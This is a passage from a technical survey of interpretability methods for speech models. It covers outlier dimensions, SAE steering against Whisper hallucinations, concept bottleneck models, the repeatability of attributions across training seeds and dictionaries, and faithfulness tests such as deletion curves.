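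Very large coordinates are common in transformers. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, found one in nearly every layer of XLSR-53. In layer 12, the largest average was 90, the next was 15 and the median was 0.9. XLSR-53 is a wav2vec 2.0 model, so this is a reason to check WavLM but doesn't prove that coordinate 414 is very large there. The correlations with formants suggest that 414 is not constant, although they compare whole utterances and the probes compare single sounds.

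This is easy to check. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) uses the usual definition of an outlier dimension, one whose values are consistently larger in size than three or five standard deviations, measured over all dimensions. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) applies the usual remedy to text models, subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If dimension 414 still led after that, the case for its phonetic role would be much stronger. Sivalingam and Thayasivam mention no such step, and they leave tests with other baselines and random seeds to future work.

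Testing dimension 414 inside WavLM would need some care too. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), an outlier dimension dominates the normalisation at the start of each block, so an error in it disturbs all the others. If one coordinate has a value of 50 and the other 767 have a typical size of 1, setting the large one to zero roughly doubles the others after normalisation. A recogniser might then fail even if the dimension held no phonetic information, so setting it to its average would be a fairer test.

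In an earlier study of WavLM, *Explaining Deep Learning Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dixit (2024) selected the dimensions that mattered most for recognising each emotion and tested how well they predicted acoustic features. Energy-related features were the most informative, followed by frequency, spectral and temporal features. This links important dimensions to familiar properties, but a dimension that encodes loudness may matter to the classifier because of something else it encodes.

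### Steering Whisper away from invented speech

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, a follow-up to *AudioSAE* by the same team, trains a logistic regression on SAE features to predict which recordings without speech Whisper will mistake for speech. Averaged over layers, the regression ranked a random recording that Whisper mistook for speech above one it correctly rejected 74 percent of the time for Whisper-small and 80 percent for Whisper-large-v3, where chance is 50 percent.

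As in the earlier work, they then shifted the $k$ features with the largest coefficients $\beta$, but now in proportion to each feature's average activation $\bar z_j$:

$$z_j'=z_j-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)\,\bar z_j$$

They used 25 features and $\alpha=3$ for the small model, and 10 features and $\alpha=5$ for the large one. The table compares this with adding a contrast direction to the same layer, the last in the encoder. Mistakes are the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper accepted as speech.

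| Model and setting | Mistakes (%) | English word error rate (%) | Chinese character error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unaltered | 72.6 | 3.5 | 22.0 |
| Small, contrast direction | 65.6 | 3.5 | 32.3 |
| Small, 25 SAE features | 14.1 | 4.5 | 79.0 |
| Large-v3, unaltered | 86.9 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Large-v3, contrast direction | 82.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Large-v3, 10 SAE features | 29.0 | 2.4 | 42.9 |

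Steering two layers of the large model lowered its mistakes slightly further, to 27.3 percent, but raised the Chinese error rate to 59.9 percent.

Reconstruction error causes part of the damage to performance on Chinese. The SAEs had not been trained on Chinese speech, and inserting one into the small model without steering raised the error rate from 22.0 to 30.4 percent, averaged over the layers. Most of the rise to 79 percent seems to come from the steering itself. Features that look specific to invented speech in English recordings evidently do something else in Chinese ones.

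Whisper's own filter also determines what counts as a mistake. Whisper discards a segment only if it gives a probability above 0.6 that there is no speech and has low average confidence in its text. The measure doesn't involve reading the transcripts, so steering can reduce the count by making Whisper less confident, whatever text it would have written.

Unlike the Parkinson's study, the experiment intervenes on the features and measures the result, which strengthens it as evidence about the model. But it tests the 25 features as a group, chosen by regression coefficients, so it doesn't show which of them matter. The researchers also didn't name the features. Shifting each feature by three times its average shows how Whisper responds to that change, which may differ from what the feature contributed to the original mistake.

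A second version of the steering only strengthened or weakened features that were already active. With few features, it reduced mistakes less than the first version in the small model. The researchers suggest that some mistakes may depend on features that are missing when they should be active. If so, scores with a baseline of zero would overlook them. Gradient times activation, integrated gradients and ablation all give 0 to an inactive feature, even if its absence caused the mistake. Measuring the feature against its average activation would give it a nonzero score.

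### Models built to be readable

All these studies must name quantities after a network has learned them. A concept bottleneck model instead uses human-readable concepts named in advance. It first predicts these concepts, $c=g(x)$, and then computes the output from them alone, $\hat y=f(c)$.

Zhang and Hain (2026), in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, built such models for emotion recognition. Separate tools transcribed the speech, estimated the speaker's age and gender, and measured five acoustic concepts: pitch level, pitch variation, intensity level, intensity variation, and speech rate. Each acoustic concept had five steps, from "very low" to "very high" or, for speech rate, from "very slow" to "very fast". A language model then received these descriptions as text and chose an emotion. They tested three language models on three speech datasets. In CREMA-D, actors say the same twelve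 neutral sentences in six emotions. IEMOCAP contains acted dialogues and MELD contains television dialogue, so the words in both also carry emotion.

Before fine-tuning, the models relied too much on the words. On CREMA-D, Qwen2.5 had a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the emotions) of 27.9 with the acoustic concepts alone. Adding the transcript lowered it to 5.9, because the model labeled nearly everything neutral. After fine-tuning, adding the transcript helped. It raised Llama 3.1's macro-F1 from 41.9 to 45.1, even though the sentences are the same for every emotion. Perhaps knowing the sentence helps the model detect whether it was spoken unusually slowly.

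To explain individual predictions, Zhang and Hain deleted one acoustic concept from the text and kept the fine-tuned model fixed. On CREMA-D, deleting speech rate changed 48 percent of the "neutral" predictions to "disgust", all for utterances in the two fastest steps. This is consistent with the collection, where neutral utterances tend to be fast and disgusted ones slow. On MELD, no deletion changed macro-F1 by more than 0.3 points, but an average score can hide changes in individual predictions. Deleting the intensity level changed 7 percent of the "happy" predictions to "neutral", and changed others from "neutral" to "happy".

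The language models were fine-tuned on inputs that always included every concept, so a missing line could have disrupted their predictions regardless of its content. This does not seem to have been the main effect, because few predictions changed for utterances in the middle steps. A missing line appears to have had much the same effect as an average value.

Qwen2.5-Omni can also take the audio directly, which gives a measure of what readability costs. The table shows macro-F1 after fine-tuning.

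| Collection | Best set of concepts | Direct audio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 45.6 | 78.7 | 33.1 |
| IEMOCAP | 75.0 | 82.7 | 7.7 |
| MELD | 38.5 | 41.1 | 2.6 |

Some of the difference may come from training, since fine-tuning on audio also adapted the audio encoder. The difference is small where the words carry the emotion and very large where only the voice does, which is where an acoustic explanation would be most useful. A longer list of concepts might narrow the gap, since this one lacks voice quality, for example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that the chosen set of concepts limits how far any such model can avoid the trade-off.

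Concept models can also be harder to interpret than they look. If a model learns its concepts and its final prediction together, a concept can carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem called leakage. A "pitch" score might be 0.71 for angry voices and 0.73 for sad ones at the same actual pitch, and the predictor could learn to use the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict "male". Such leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy.

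*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts. If the true concepts allow 80 percent and the model gets 88, the extra 8 points come from other information. Correcting a concept by hand can then make the predictions worse, because the correction erases this hidden information. Restricting concepts to yes or no reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

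Zhang and Hain's models allow little leakage through the acoustic concepts, because the tools that measured the concepts were not trained on emotion labels and each concept has only five levels. These restrictions partly explain the models' large loss of accuracy on CREMA-D. A concept model that lost less accuracy would need to be checked for leakage before anyone credited its accuracy to its concepts.

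Explanations added after training keep the original model's accuracy, but its predictions can also depend on information outside the named dimensions, carried by the reconstruction error or by unnamed features. For the Parkinson's detector, only four of the 64 entries have published names. Setting the other 60 to their averages and measuring F1 again would show how much of the detector's performance remains when only those four vary. Training a concept model would not show this, because it would be a different model and might reach the same diagnosis from different evidence.

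## Whether an attribution repeats

The score of an internal dimension, such as an entry in the Parkinson's detector's dictionary, depends on the particular trained model, autoencoder and baseline used. Another researcher could easily have ended up with different ones. If the scores then changed a lot, it would be hard to say what they measured.

It makes sense to check whether an attribution repeats before checking whether it is correct, because disagreement between attributions limits how accurate they can be on average. For example, if an output depends on 20 of a recording's 100 frames, and two attributions each mark 20 frames but share only 10, they can average at most 15 correct frames. Even if one is entirely correct, the other has only 10 correct frames. Checking for repeatability also doesn't require knowing what the model uses. But this limit on accuracy assumes that both attributions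 describe the same model, or at least models that depend on the same frames.

Researchers can repeat an attribution while changing any of these:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a disagreement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of perturbations | Model and recording | The method used too few samples |
| Baseline | Model and recording | The scores answer different questions |
| Small details of the audio | Model | The method is unstable, or the model responds differently to the new sound |
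| Training seed | Architecture, training data and recording | The method is unstable, or the models use different cues |
| Autoencoder seed | Speech model and recording | Several dictionaries describe the same vectors |

LIME, Kernel SHAP and SPES sample their perturbations at random, so their scores vary between runs even for the same model and recording. Gradients, integrated gradients and ablation involve no sampling and give the same scores every time, which makes them look more dependable than they may be. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) report in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* that the explanations of audio deepfake detectors can be altered while the prediction stays the same.

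### Nine models trained alike

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec2-base, a small wav2vec 2.0 model, nine times for each of three tasks, varying the training seed. For gender and speaker identification they used 12,040 recordings from Common Voice, 301 from each of 40 speakers. For intent classification they used Fluent Speech Commands, with separate heads for the action, the object and the location. They froze the convolutional layers and trained only the transformer layers and the heads. Accuracy was 0.990 for speaker identification and at least 0.997 for everything else.

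They then applied gradient saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation to every model, with silence as the baseline where a method needs one. They used each method to score three types of input: the waveform, a spectrogram and the output of the convolutional layers. To score spectrograms, they added an inverse Fourier transform before the model to convert each spectrogram back into a waveform. Perturbing single samples would have taken too long, so for LIME and ablation they perturbed the waveform in 10-millisecond segments.

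They compared the scores at three levels of aggregation: as they were, summed over 20-millisecond frames, and averaged over words. To measure how well two models $i$ and $j$ agreed, they took the 20 percent of positions with the highest scores in each model and counted how many were the same. The inter-seed agreement (ISA) is the average share over $N$ recordings:

$$\mathrm{ISA}_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\big|\mathrm{top}_{20\%}(A_i^n)\cap \mathrm{top}_{20\%}(A_j^n)\big|}{\big|\mathrm{top}_{20\%}(A_i^n)\big|}$$

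Here $A_i^n$ is the set of scores that the method gives recording $n$ in model $i$. For a recording of 100 frames, the measure compares two sets of 20 frames. If they share 10 frames, the agreement is 0.5. Two random sets would share 4 frames on average, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2. Nine models make 36 pairs, and Shen and colleagues report the median and spread over these pairs.

Without aggregation, the median agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations of method and input. The exception was integrated gradients on the convolutional output for gender, with a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread. Integrated gradients was generally the most reliable method, but its agreement didn't exceed 0.5 on most tasks. LIME was barely above chance in most cases. The choice of method generally mattered more than the type of input.

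LIME's result may be due more to sampling than to speech. LIME fits one coefficient for each part, and a two-second command has 200 parts of 10 milliseconds. Unless LIME makes many more than 200 altered copies, its coefficients will be mostly noise. The paper doesn't give the number of copies.

Adding up the scores by frame or word afterwards didn't help. On the convolutional output, the pattern was much the same as for the raw scores, and agreement on intent stayed below 0.6 even for whole words. Shen and colleagues found this surprising, because averaging should smooth out small differences. One possible reason is that they kept the signs of the scores. If large positive and negative scores within a word nearly cancel, the average is small, and modest differences between models can still change which word ranks first.

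Perturbing whole words directly worked much better, but only for intent. When LIME and ablation treated each word as a single part, agreement on the action and object rose well above the level for averaged scores. Agreement on the location rose less, perhaps because commands contain redundant clues to it. If a command mentions no room, there would also be no particular word for the models' attributions to agree on. For gender and speakers, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

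Shen and colleagues conclude that standard attribution methods are generally unreliable for speech, except when they perturb whole words in a task that depends on words. They attribute the poor results at fine resolution to correlation between neighbouring samples.

### What an agreement of 0.5 means

Some of the low scores may come from the 20 percent cutoff. Suppose only the word "down" matters, and it lasts 10 of the 100 frames. If two models both rank those 10 frames first, each still has to fill the other 10 places in its top 20 from 90 frames whose scores are noise. They would share about 1.1 of those by chance, so the agreement would be about 11.1 out of 20, or 0.56, even though the models agree completely about what matters.

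A cue that lasts longer than the cutoff causes a similar problem. If 40 frames matter equally and each model's top 20 are a random half of them, the two sets share 10 on average, which gives an agreement of 0.5. In some tasks, the models could therefore agree fairly well even if the median is only 0.5 or 0.6. Repeating the comparison with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 40 percent would show how much this matters.

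Perturbing words and averaging over words both use words as units and a 20 percent cutoff, which is one word in a five-word command. Perturbing words worked better, and the improvement must come from how the method produced the scores, not from the cutoff.

### Do the nine models use the same cues?

Low agreement shows that a method is unreliable only if the nine models depend on the same parts of the recording. Shen and colleagues state this as an assumption and support it by noting that the models start from the same pretrained checkpoint, have frozen convolutional layers, and reach nearly the same accuracy with nearly the same outputs.

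None of these reasons is strong. Freezing the convolutional layers gives every transformer the same vectors, but the transformer layers and heads determine which vectors affect the output, and the transformer layers changed during training. The shared checkpoint makes similar solutions more likely but does not guarantee them. Models that are each right 99 percent of the time must agree on nearly every output, even if they use different cues.

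Redundant cues make the problem worse. One speaker model might rely mostly on the beginning of a recording and another on the end. Both would identify the speaker, but their attributions would differ even if each were perfectly accurate. Gender models could vary even more. The speaker models must have been trained on recordings of all 40 speakers, and if the gender models used the same split, they could succeed by recognising the 40 individual voices without learning anything general about gender.

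The models could differ in ways that show up in their mistakes but not in their correct answers. Shen and colleagues measured agreement between the nine models with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

| Task | Kappa, recordings with at least one error | Kappa, all recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.356 | 0.999 |
| Speaker | 0.677 | 0.983 |
| Action | 0.520 | 0.997 |
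| Object | 0.602 | 0.999 |
| Location | 0.591 | 0.999 |

The models often disagree on the recordings that at least one of them got wrong, but this is also weak evidence that they use somewhat different cues. Leaving out every recording that all nine models got right lowers kappa, and there are very few errors. With about 2,400 test recordings for gender, an accuracy of 0.999 means two or three mistakes per model, so the kappa of 0.356 was probably computed on a couple of dozen recordings at most.

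In the published version of their paper, Shen and colleagues add that their assumption aligns with that of Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. That study is more cautious. Atanasova and colleagues write that similar predictions do not guarantee similar reasoning, and they measure the similarity instead of assuming it. For pairs of models with the same architecture, including some models with random, untrained weights, they compute how much the internal activations differ on a given text and how much the explanations differ. A consistent explanation method should give similar explanations when the activations are similar and different ones when they are not.

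Their measure could be applied fairly easily to the nine speech models, since all the activations are available. But it also has a weakness, because two models can have similar activations on average and still differ in the few directions that their classification heads use.

Explanations can vary between equally good text models. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned the French text model CamemBERT 200 times to distinguish opinion articles from news. They selected groups of models whose accuracy did not differ significantly and explained the models' predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules, without sampling.

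Explanations from different models correlated at only 0.12 to 0.18 for one short text and at 0.34 to 0.47 for another. In one news article, two models put most weight on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third put it on words for parties, the government and the European Union. Bogaert and colleagues argue that if equally good models have different explanations, presenting just one is partly arbitrary, so researchers should report how the explanations are distributed. They don't treat the disagreement as a failure of the method.

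*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attributions between models that predict the same class for the same input, and cautions that low agreement does not conclusively show that the models use different causal mechanisms.

### Separating the model from the method

Researchers can test whether an attribution repeats by running it again on the same fixed model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a version with two random seeds, one for training the model and one for the explanation method. Varying each seed while holding the other fixed shows how much variation it causes.

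One way to test whether LIME's attributions repeat on speech is to run it five times on each of the nine models. If agreement between runs on the same model is about 0.2, LIME's sampling is enough to explain its poor score. If that agreement is 0.9 but agreement between runs on different models is still 0.2, the variation comes from the models or from LIME's sensitivity to small differences between them.

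*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) made such a comparison for networks trained on data from four online courses. Varying the model's seed changed the importance scores a great deal, while varying the explanation's seed changed them much less, and hardly at all in two courses. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) averaged a text model's weights during training, which made attention weights, gradients and LIME explanations more consistent across seeds. The explanation methods had not changed, so at least some of the inconsistency had come from training.

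Repeating the measurement tells us nothing about integrated gradients or ablation, since they always give the same scores for the same model. Their disagreement across seeds has to start with differences between the models, but these could be differences that hardly affect the output. Take two functions of one input:

$$f_1(x)=x,\qquad f_2(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The outputs of $f_1$ and $f_2$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the gradient of $f_1$ is always 1, while the gradient of $f_2$ varies between −9 and 11. Gradient saliency would therefore give the two models very different scores. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would give $f_1(x)-f_1(0)$ and $f_2(x)-f_2(0)$, which differ by at most 0.01. Real networks have thousands of inputs, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but it may explain why integrated gradients agreed better than the other methods in Shen and colleagues'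 experiment.

A swap test would get closer to what the models use. Take the 20 frames that model A's attribution ranks highest and silence them in model B. Then silence model B's own top 20 frames, and finally 20 random ones:

- If B's own frames do much more damage than A's, the two models probably depend on different sounds, and the attributions were right to differ.
- If both sets do the same damage and more than random frames do, B uses the sounds in both, and each attribution may have found only part of them.
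- If neither set does more damage than random frames, the attributions may be mostly noise.

Cues to gender and speaker identity are redundant, so silencing a fifth of the recording might have no effect, whichever frames are chosen. In that case, the experimenters could keep only the chosen frames and silence the rest.

### Matching dimensions from different runs

Frames are easy to compare across models because frame 40 starts as the same 25 milliseconds of sound in every model. Internal dimensions are harder to compare because networks pretrained from different random initial weights may store the same property in different coordinates. Two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint do start with the same coordinates, so a researcher can compare dimension 414 in both.

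Comparisons of principal directions should ignore the sign, because $v$ and $-v$ describe the same axis. If two directions account for nearly the same variance, computing them from a new set of recordings can rotate them within the plane they span, even if the plane itself is stable.

SAE features come in an arbitrary order, so researchers have to match them across SAEs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They matched the features' encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

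In the text model Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42 percent of them. In the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 percent. About 35 percent of the features in a Pythia SAE appeared in none of eight others. Many of these unmatched features still had names that accurately predicted when they would be active, so an interpretable feature can disappear when someone retrains the SAE.

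Smaller dictionaries seem to repeat better when they are retrained. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature SAE five times and matched 93.3 percent of the features on average. For HuBERT SAEs with 6,144 features, *AudioSAE* matched between 7 and 70 percent on speech, depending on the layer. This is mildly encouraging for the Parkinson's detector, whose dictionary has 64 entries, but that dictionary would still have to be retrained to test whether its entries repeat.

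In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of the text model GPT-2. They computed how often each feature of one SAE had a match in the other 95. About 52 percent of the features were stable, with a match in at least 95 percent of the SAEs, and about 10 percent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 percent.

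Removing some of the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Unstable features may matter more in speech models, because a brief burst of noise is also a surface detail and may be what distinguishes /t/ from /p/.

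Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features span much the same subspace in each dictionary, even though their individual directions differ. In the earlier example of a linear head, rotating the axes changed the individual contributions but not their total. Adding up the scores of all the features in a shared subspace may therefore give a repeatable total even if the individual scores change with every dictionary.

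Testing for stability can also identify features that only look meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatically generated names for the features could still score well.

However, a feature that appears in every training run may already exist as a neuron in the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate a feed-forward layer instead of reconstructing its vectors. In most configurations, more than half of the features shared between seeds were neurons of the original layer. If the same is true of speech models, researchers may be able to find the most repeatable dimensions of a feed-forward layer without training a dictionary.

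### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph extends these scores from one layer to the next. Each entry is the derivative of one feature's encoder score with respect to the activation of a feature in the previous layer. The encoder score is the number an SAE computes before selecting which features to keep. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested how well such graphs carry over between SAEs trained from six different seeds on two layers of the text model Pythia-70M.

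Li first paired each feature in one dictionary with at most one feature in the other. The graph reproduced this way scored only 0.22, where 1 is an exact match and 0 is no better than a graph of zeros. Writing each feature as a combination of several features from the other dictionary raised the score to 0.57. Only a fifth of the decoder directions could be matched well by a single feature. Much of the apparent difference between the graphs therefore comes from describing the same connections with different features.

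Another cause is the rule that keeps only the $k$ largest encoder scores. Suppose an SAE keeps two features and the three highest scores are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49. The third feature gets an activation of 0. If its score rises by 0.02, its activation becomes 0.51 and the second feature's activation drops to 0. An explanation that lists only active features would then replace the second feature with the third, although the scores hardly moved.

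This happened often in Li's experiments. For the features active in one dictionary, the combined features reproduced 0.85 of the graph when the other dictionary kept all its features, but only 0.47 when it kept just its active ones. Adding back the 10 percent of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the loss, while adding back a random 10 percent recovered 11 percent. Listing the features just below the cutoff would therefore make such explanations more repeatable.

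The same cutoff also affects interventions. Across five pairs of public SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. An ordinary attribution graph misses these changes because it keeps the set of active features fixed. On one pair, updating that set cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model, the updated ones were worse than those from the ordinary graph at predicting its choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that switch on and off may have large activations but little effect on the output.

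Researchers often reduce such a graph to a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for most of a behaviour. The circuit they find also depends on the settings of the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two settings in one method for finding circuits in a Llama model. The resulting circuit had a Jaccard similarity of 0.086 with the typical one, which means only 8.6 percent of the connections in either circuit were in both.

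Resampling the test sentences can also change which circuit is found, but some of that variation may reflect real differences in how the model processes the sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, and therefore searches for each template's circuit separately. A speech model might likewise use one set of features for "Turn the heat down" and another for "Decrease the heat". A researcher who pooled recordings of both commands would get a different attribution each time the mix changed, even if the attribution method were perfectly reliable for each command.

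## Whether an attribution is right

An attribution can be the same on every run and still be wrong. Nobody has a record of what a trained network used to make a prediction, so researchers test attributions indirectly, usually by changing the recording or the network and checking whether the output changes in line with the attribution scores.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, researchers remove the parts of a recording one after another, starting with the highest score, and plot the model's output. Let $f_k$ be the output, such as the probability of the predicted class, after they have removed $k$ of the $n$ parts. If the scores are right, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small:

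$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

An insertion test starts with everything masked and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area is better.

Suppose an intent classifier is given recordings of "Turn the bedroom heat down" with some words deleted. It gives "decrease" a probability of 0.9 as long as the audio contains "down", and 0.2 otherwise. The table shows the deletion curves for two rankings of the five words.

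| Rank of "down" | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Random rankings also average 0.55, so the ranking that puts "down" third is no better than chance.

Deletion and insertion can give different results for which of two rankings is better. Suppose only two of five parts, $a$ and $b$, affect the output, which is either 1 or 0. One ranking puts both at the top, and the other wrongly puts $b$ last.

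| Ranking | Either cue is enough: deletion | Either cue is enough: insertion | Both are needed: deletion | Both are needed: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, then the rest | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| a, the rest, then b | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When either cue is enough, only deletion exposes the mistake. When both are needed, only insertion does.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that two closely related measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the selected parts are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those parts remain. They argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. An evaluator needs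 deletion to find out whether the classifier would have failed without "down", and insertion to find out whether "down" alone would trigger the command.

A transcript has no single probability to plot, and an early mistake can change the rest of the text. Fucci and colleagues therefore tested SPES by deleting the highest-scoring parts of each spectrogram in steps of 5 percent and plotting the word error rate over the whole test set. Errors rise as more audio is deleted, so a larger area under the curve is better. On English talks, SPES scored 92.5, a version that hides single bins instead of patches scored 71.4, and a method based on added noise scored 65.0. For translation into German, they plotted translation quality, so a smaller area was better, and the scores were 2.3, 8.8 and 10.9 in the same order. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which explains image classifiers, removes the least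 relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better. Readers can therefore interpret an area only if the researchers state the order of removal and the quantity they plotted.

The test may have favoured the patches somewhat. Deleting a whole patch removes the information in it, whereas deleting the same number of scattered bins leaves neighbouring bins that carry much the same information. A map whose high scores form solid regions can therefore do better than an equally accurate map whose high scores are scattered.

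Reducing a curve to one number also loses its shape. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), another study of images, occlusion had the steeper curves at first, but the paper's own masks overtook it after about 20 percent of the pixels and had better areas under the curve overall. Occlusion would still be the better choice for a reader who looks only at the few highest-scoring regions.

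### Audio the model has never heard

Like perturbation methods, these tests produce audio unlike the training data, so the output may collapse even if the silenced frames contained no evidence.

One reply is to use a more natural filler. For images, *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces pixels with a heavily blurred copy of the picture, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* also tests noisy linear interpolation. The zeros in SPES resemble the masks its models saw in training, but that defence is weaker towards the end of the curve, where the test has removed nearly the whole spectrogram. A filler can also restore what the test removed. For example, interpolating across a short gap in a steady vowel would restore the vowel, and the test would wrongly suggest that the model didn't need it.

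Another reply is to remove the highest-scoring parts from the training and test data, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. The test data then has the same kind of gaps as the data the new model was trained on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reports that Hooker and colleagues used this test and found that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

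But retraining tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose a speaker classifier relies only on the first second of each recording. If researchers remove that second and retrain, the new classifier can learn to recognise the same voices from the rest. Accuracy stays high and the attribution looks wrong, although it was right about the original model. Retraining measures a property of the data, namely whether the removed parts held information that was available nowhere else.

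A random control takes less compute and keeps the model fixed. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) compares each deletion and insertion curve for handwriting with the curve for pixels chosen at random. Random removal also produces unnatural inputs, so the gap between the curves is better evidence than either curve alone.

For speech, the control should silence the same amount of audio in the same pattern as the mask being tested. Silencing one stretch of 200 milliseconds can remove a word, while silencing ten scattered frames of 20 milliseconds mostly produces clicks. Moving the same mask to a random place in the recording would be a fairer comparison.

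Even with such controls, the curves describe how the model responds to damaged audio. Ranjan and colleagues therefore call their insertion and deletion curves proxy evidence and don't claim to prove that the marked frames are sufficient.

### Recordings with a known answer

Some recordings have labels that indicate where the evidence for an output should be. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) describes an early test that used such labels. The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of read English in which linguists marked the start and end of every speech sound. The researchers explained the output of a phoneme recogniser, built with the Kaldi toolkit, on one sentence from each of 630 speakers.

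LIME silenced random segments of the sentence and recorded whether the recogniser still produced each phoneme. Wu and colleagues then checked whether the phoneme's own segment was among the one, three or five segments LIME ranked highest. Two versions of LIME silenced only segments within a short window, and one of these used equal 70-millisecond pieces instead of TIMIT's segments.

| Ranking | In top 1 | In top 3 | In top 5 |
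|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, TIMIT segments | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LIME with window, TIMIT segments | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| LIME with window, 70 ms pieces | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Random | 0.00–0.03 | 0.06–0.12 | 0.13–0.16 |

The 70-millisecond pieces score high partly because they were judged by a looser rule. Nearly 40 percent of the labelled segments overlapped more than one piece, and finding any of those pieces counted as a success, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The window may also raise the scores. The paper describes it both as lying around the phoneme and as sliding along the recording. If it lies around the phoneme, distant segments have little chance of ranking high, so a random ranking of the whole sentence is too easy to beat.

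A good score on this test also doesn't require any knowledge of the recogniser, since a program that aligns phonemes with audio would score almost perfectly without running it. Fucci and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that SPES scores were higher on average inside a word's time span than outside it. They classed this as evidence of plausibility.

A bad score is also ambiguous, because the labels show where a phoneme is, not what the recogniser used to identify it. Some of the evidence for a /d/ is in the following vowel, where the tongue's movement changes the formants. A recogniser might also use the preceding phonemes to predict a /d/. An attribution that marked those neighbours would score badly even if it described the recogniser correctly. More generally, a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, in which case an attribution that doesn't match the label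 may be correct.

When an attribution doesn't mark the labelled sound, silencing only that sound helps to show whether the attribution is wrong. If the output changes, and a control mask has no such effect, the attribution has probably missed something the output depends on. If the output stays the same, the model can use other evidence, and the label is a poor guide to what the attribution should have marked.

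The test is most convincing when the model couldn't have given the right output without the labelled part, as with the cue words in the French homophone study. Researchers could also create such a case by adding a faint tone to every training recording of one class. They would confirm that the trained model can't recognise the class without the tone, then check whether the attribution marks the tone.

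### Did the model listen in the right place?

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a known-answer test to five audio language models, using everyday sounds instead of speech. They built 1,000 ten-second scenes by placing separate recordings of sounds, such as a dog or a slamming door, over neutral background noise. They then asked each model yes-or-no questions about which sounds occurred, in what order and how often.

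They then divided each scene into 20 half-second windows and estimated each window's Shapley value by silencing windows. These values measured how much each window contributed to the model's preference for its own answer over the opposite one, whether or not its answer was correct.

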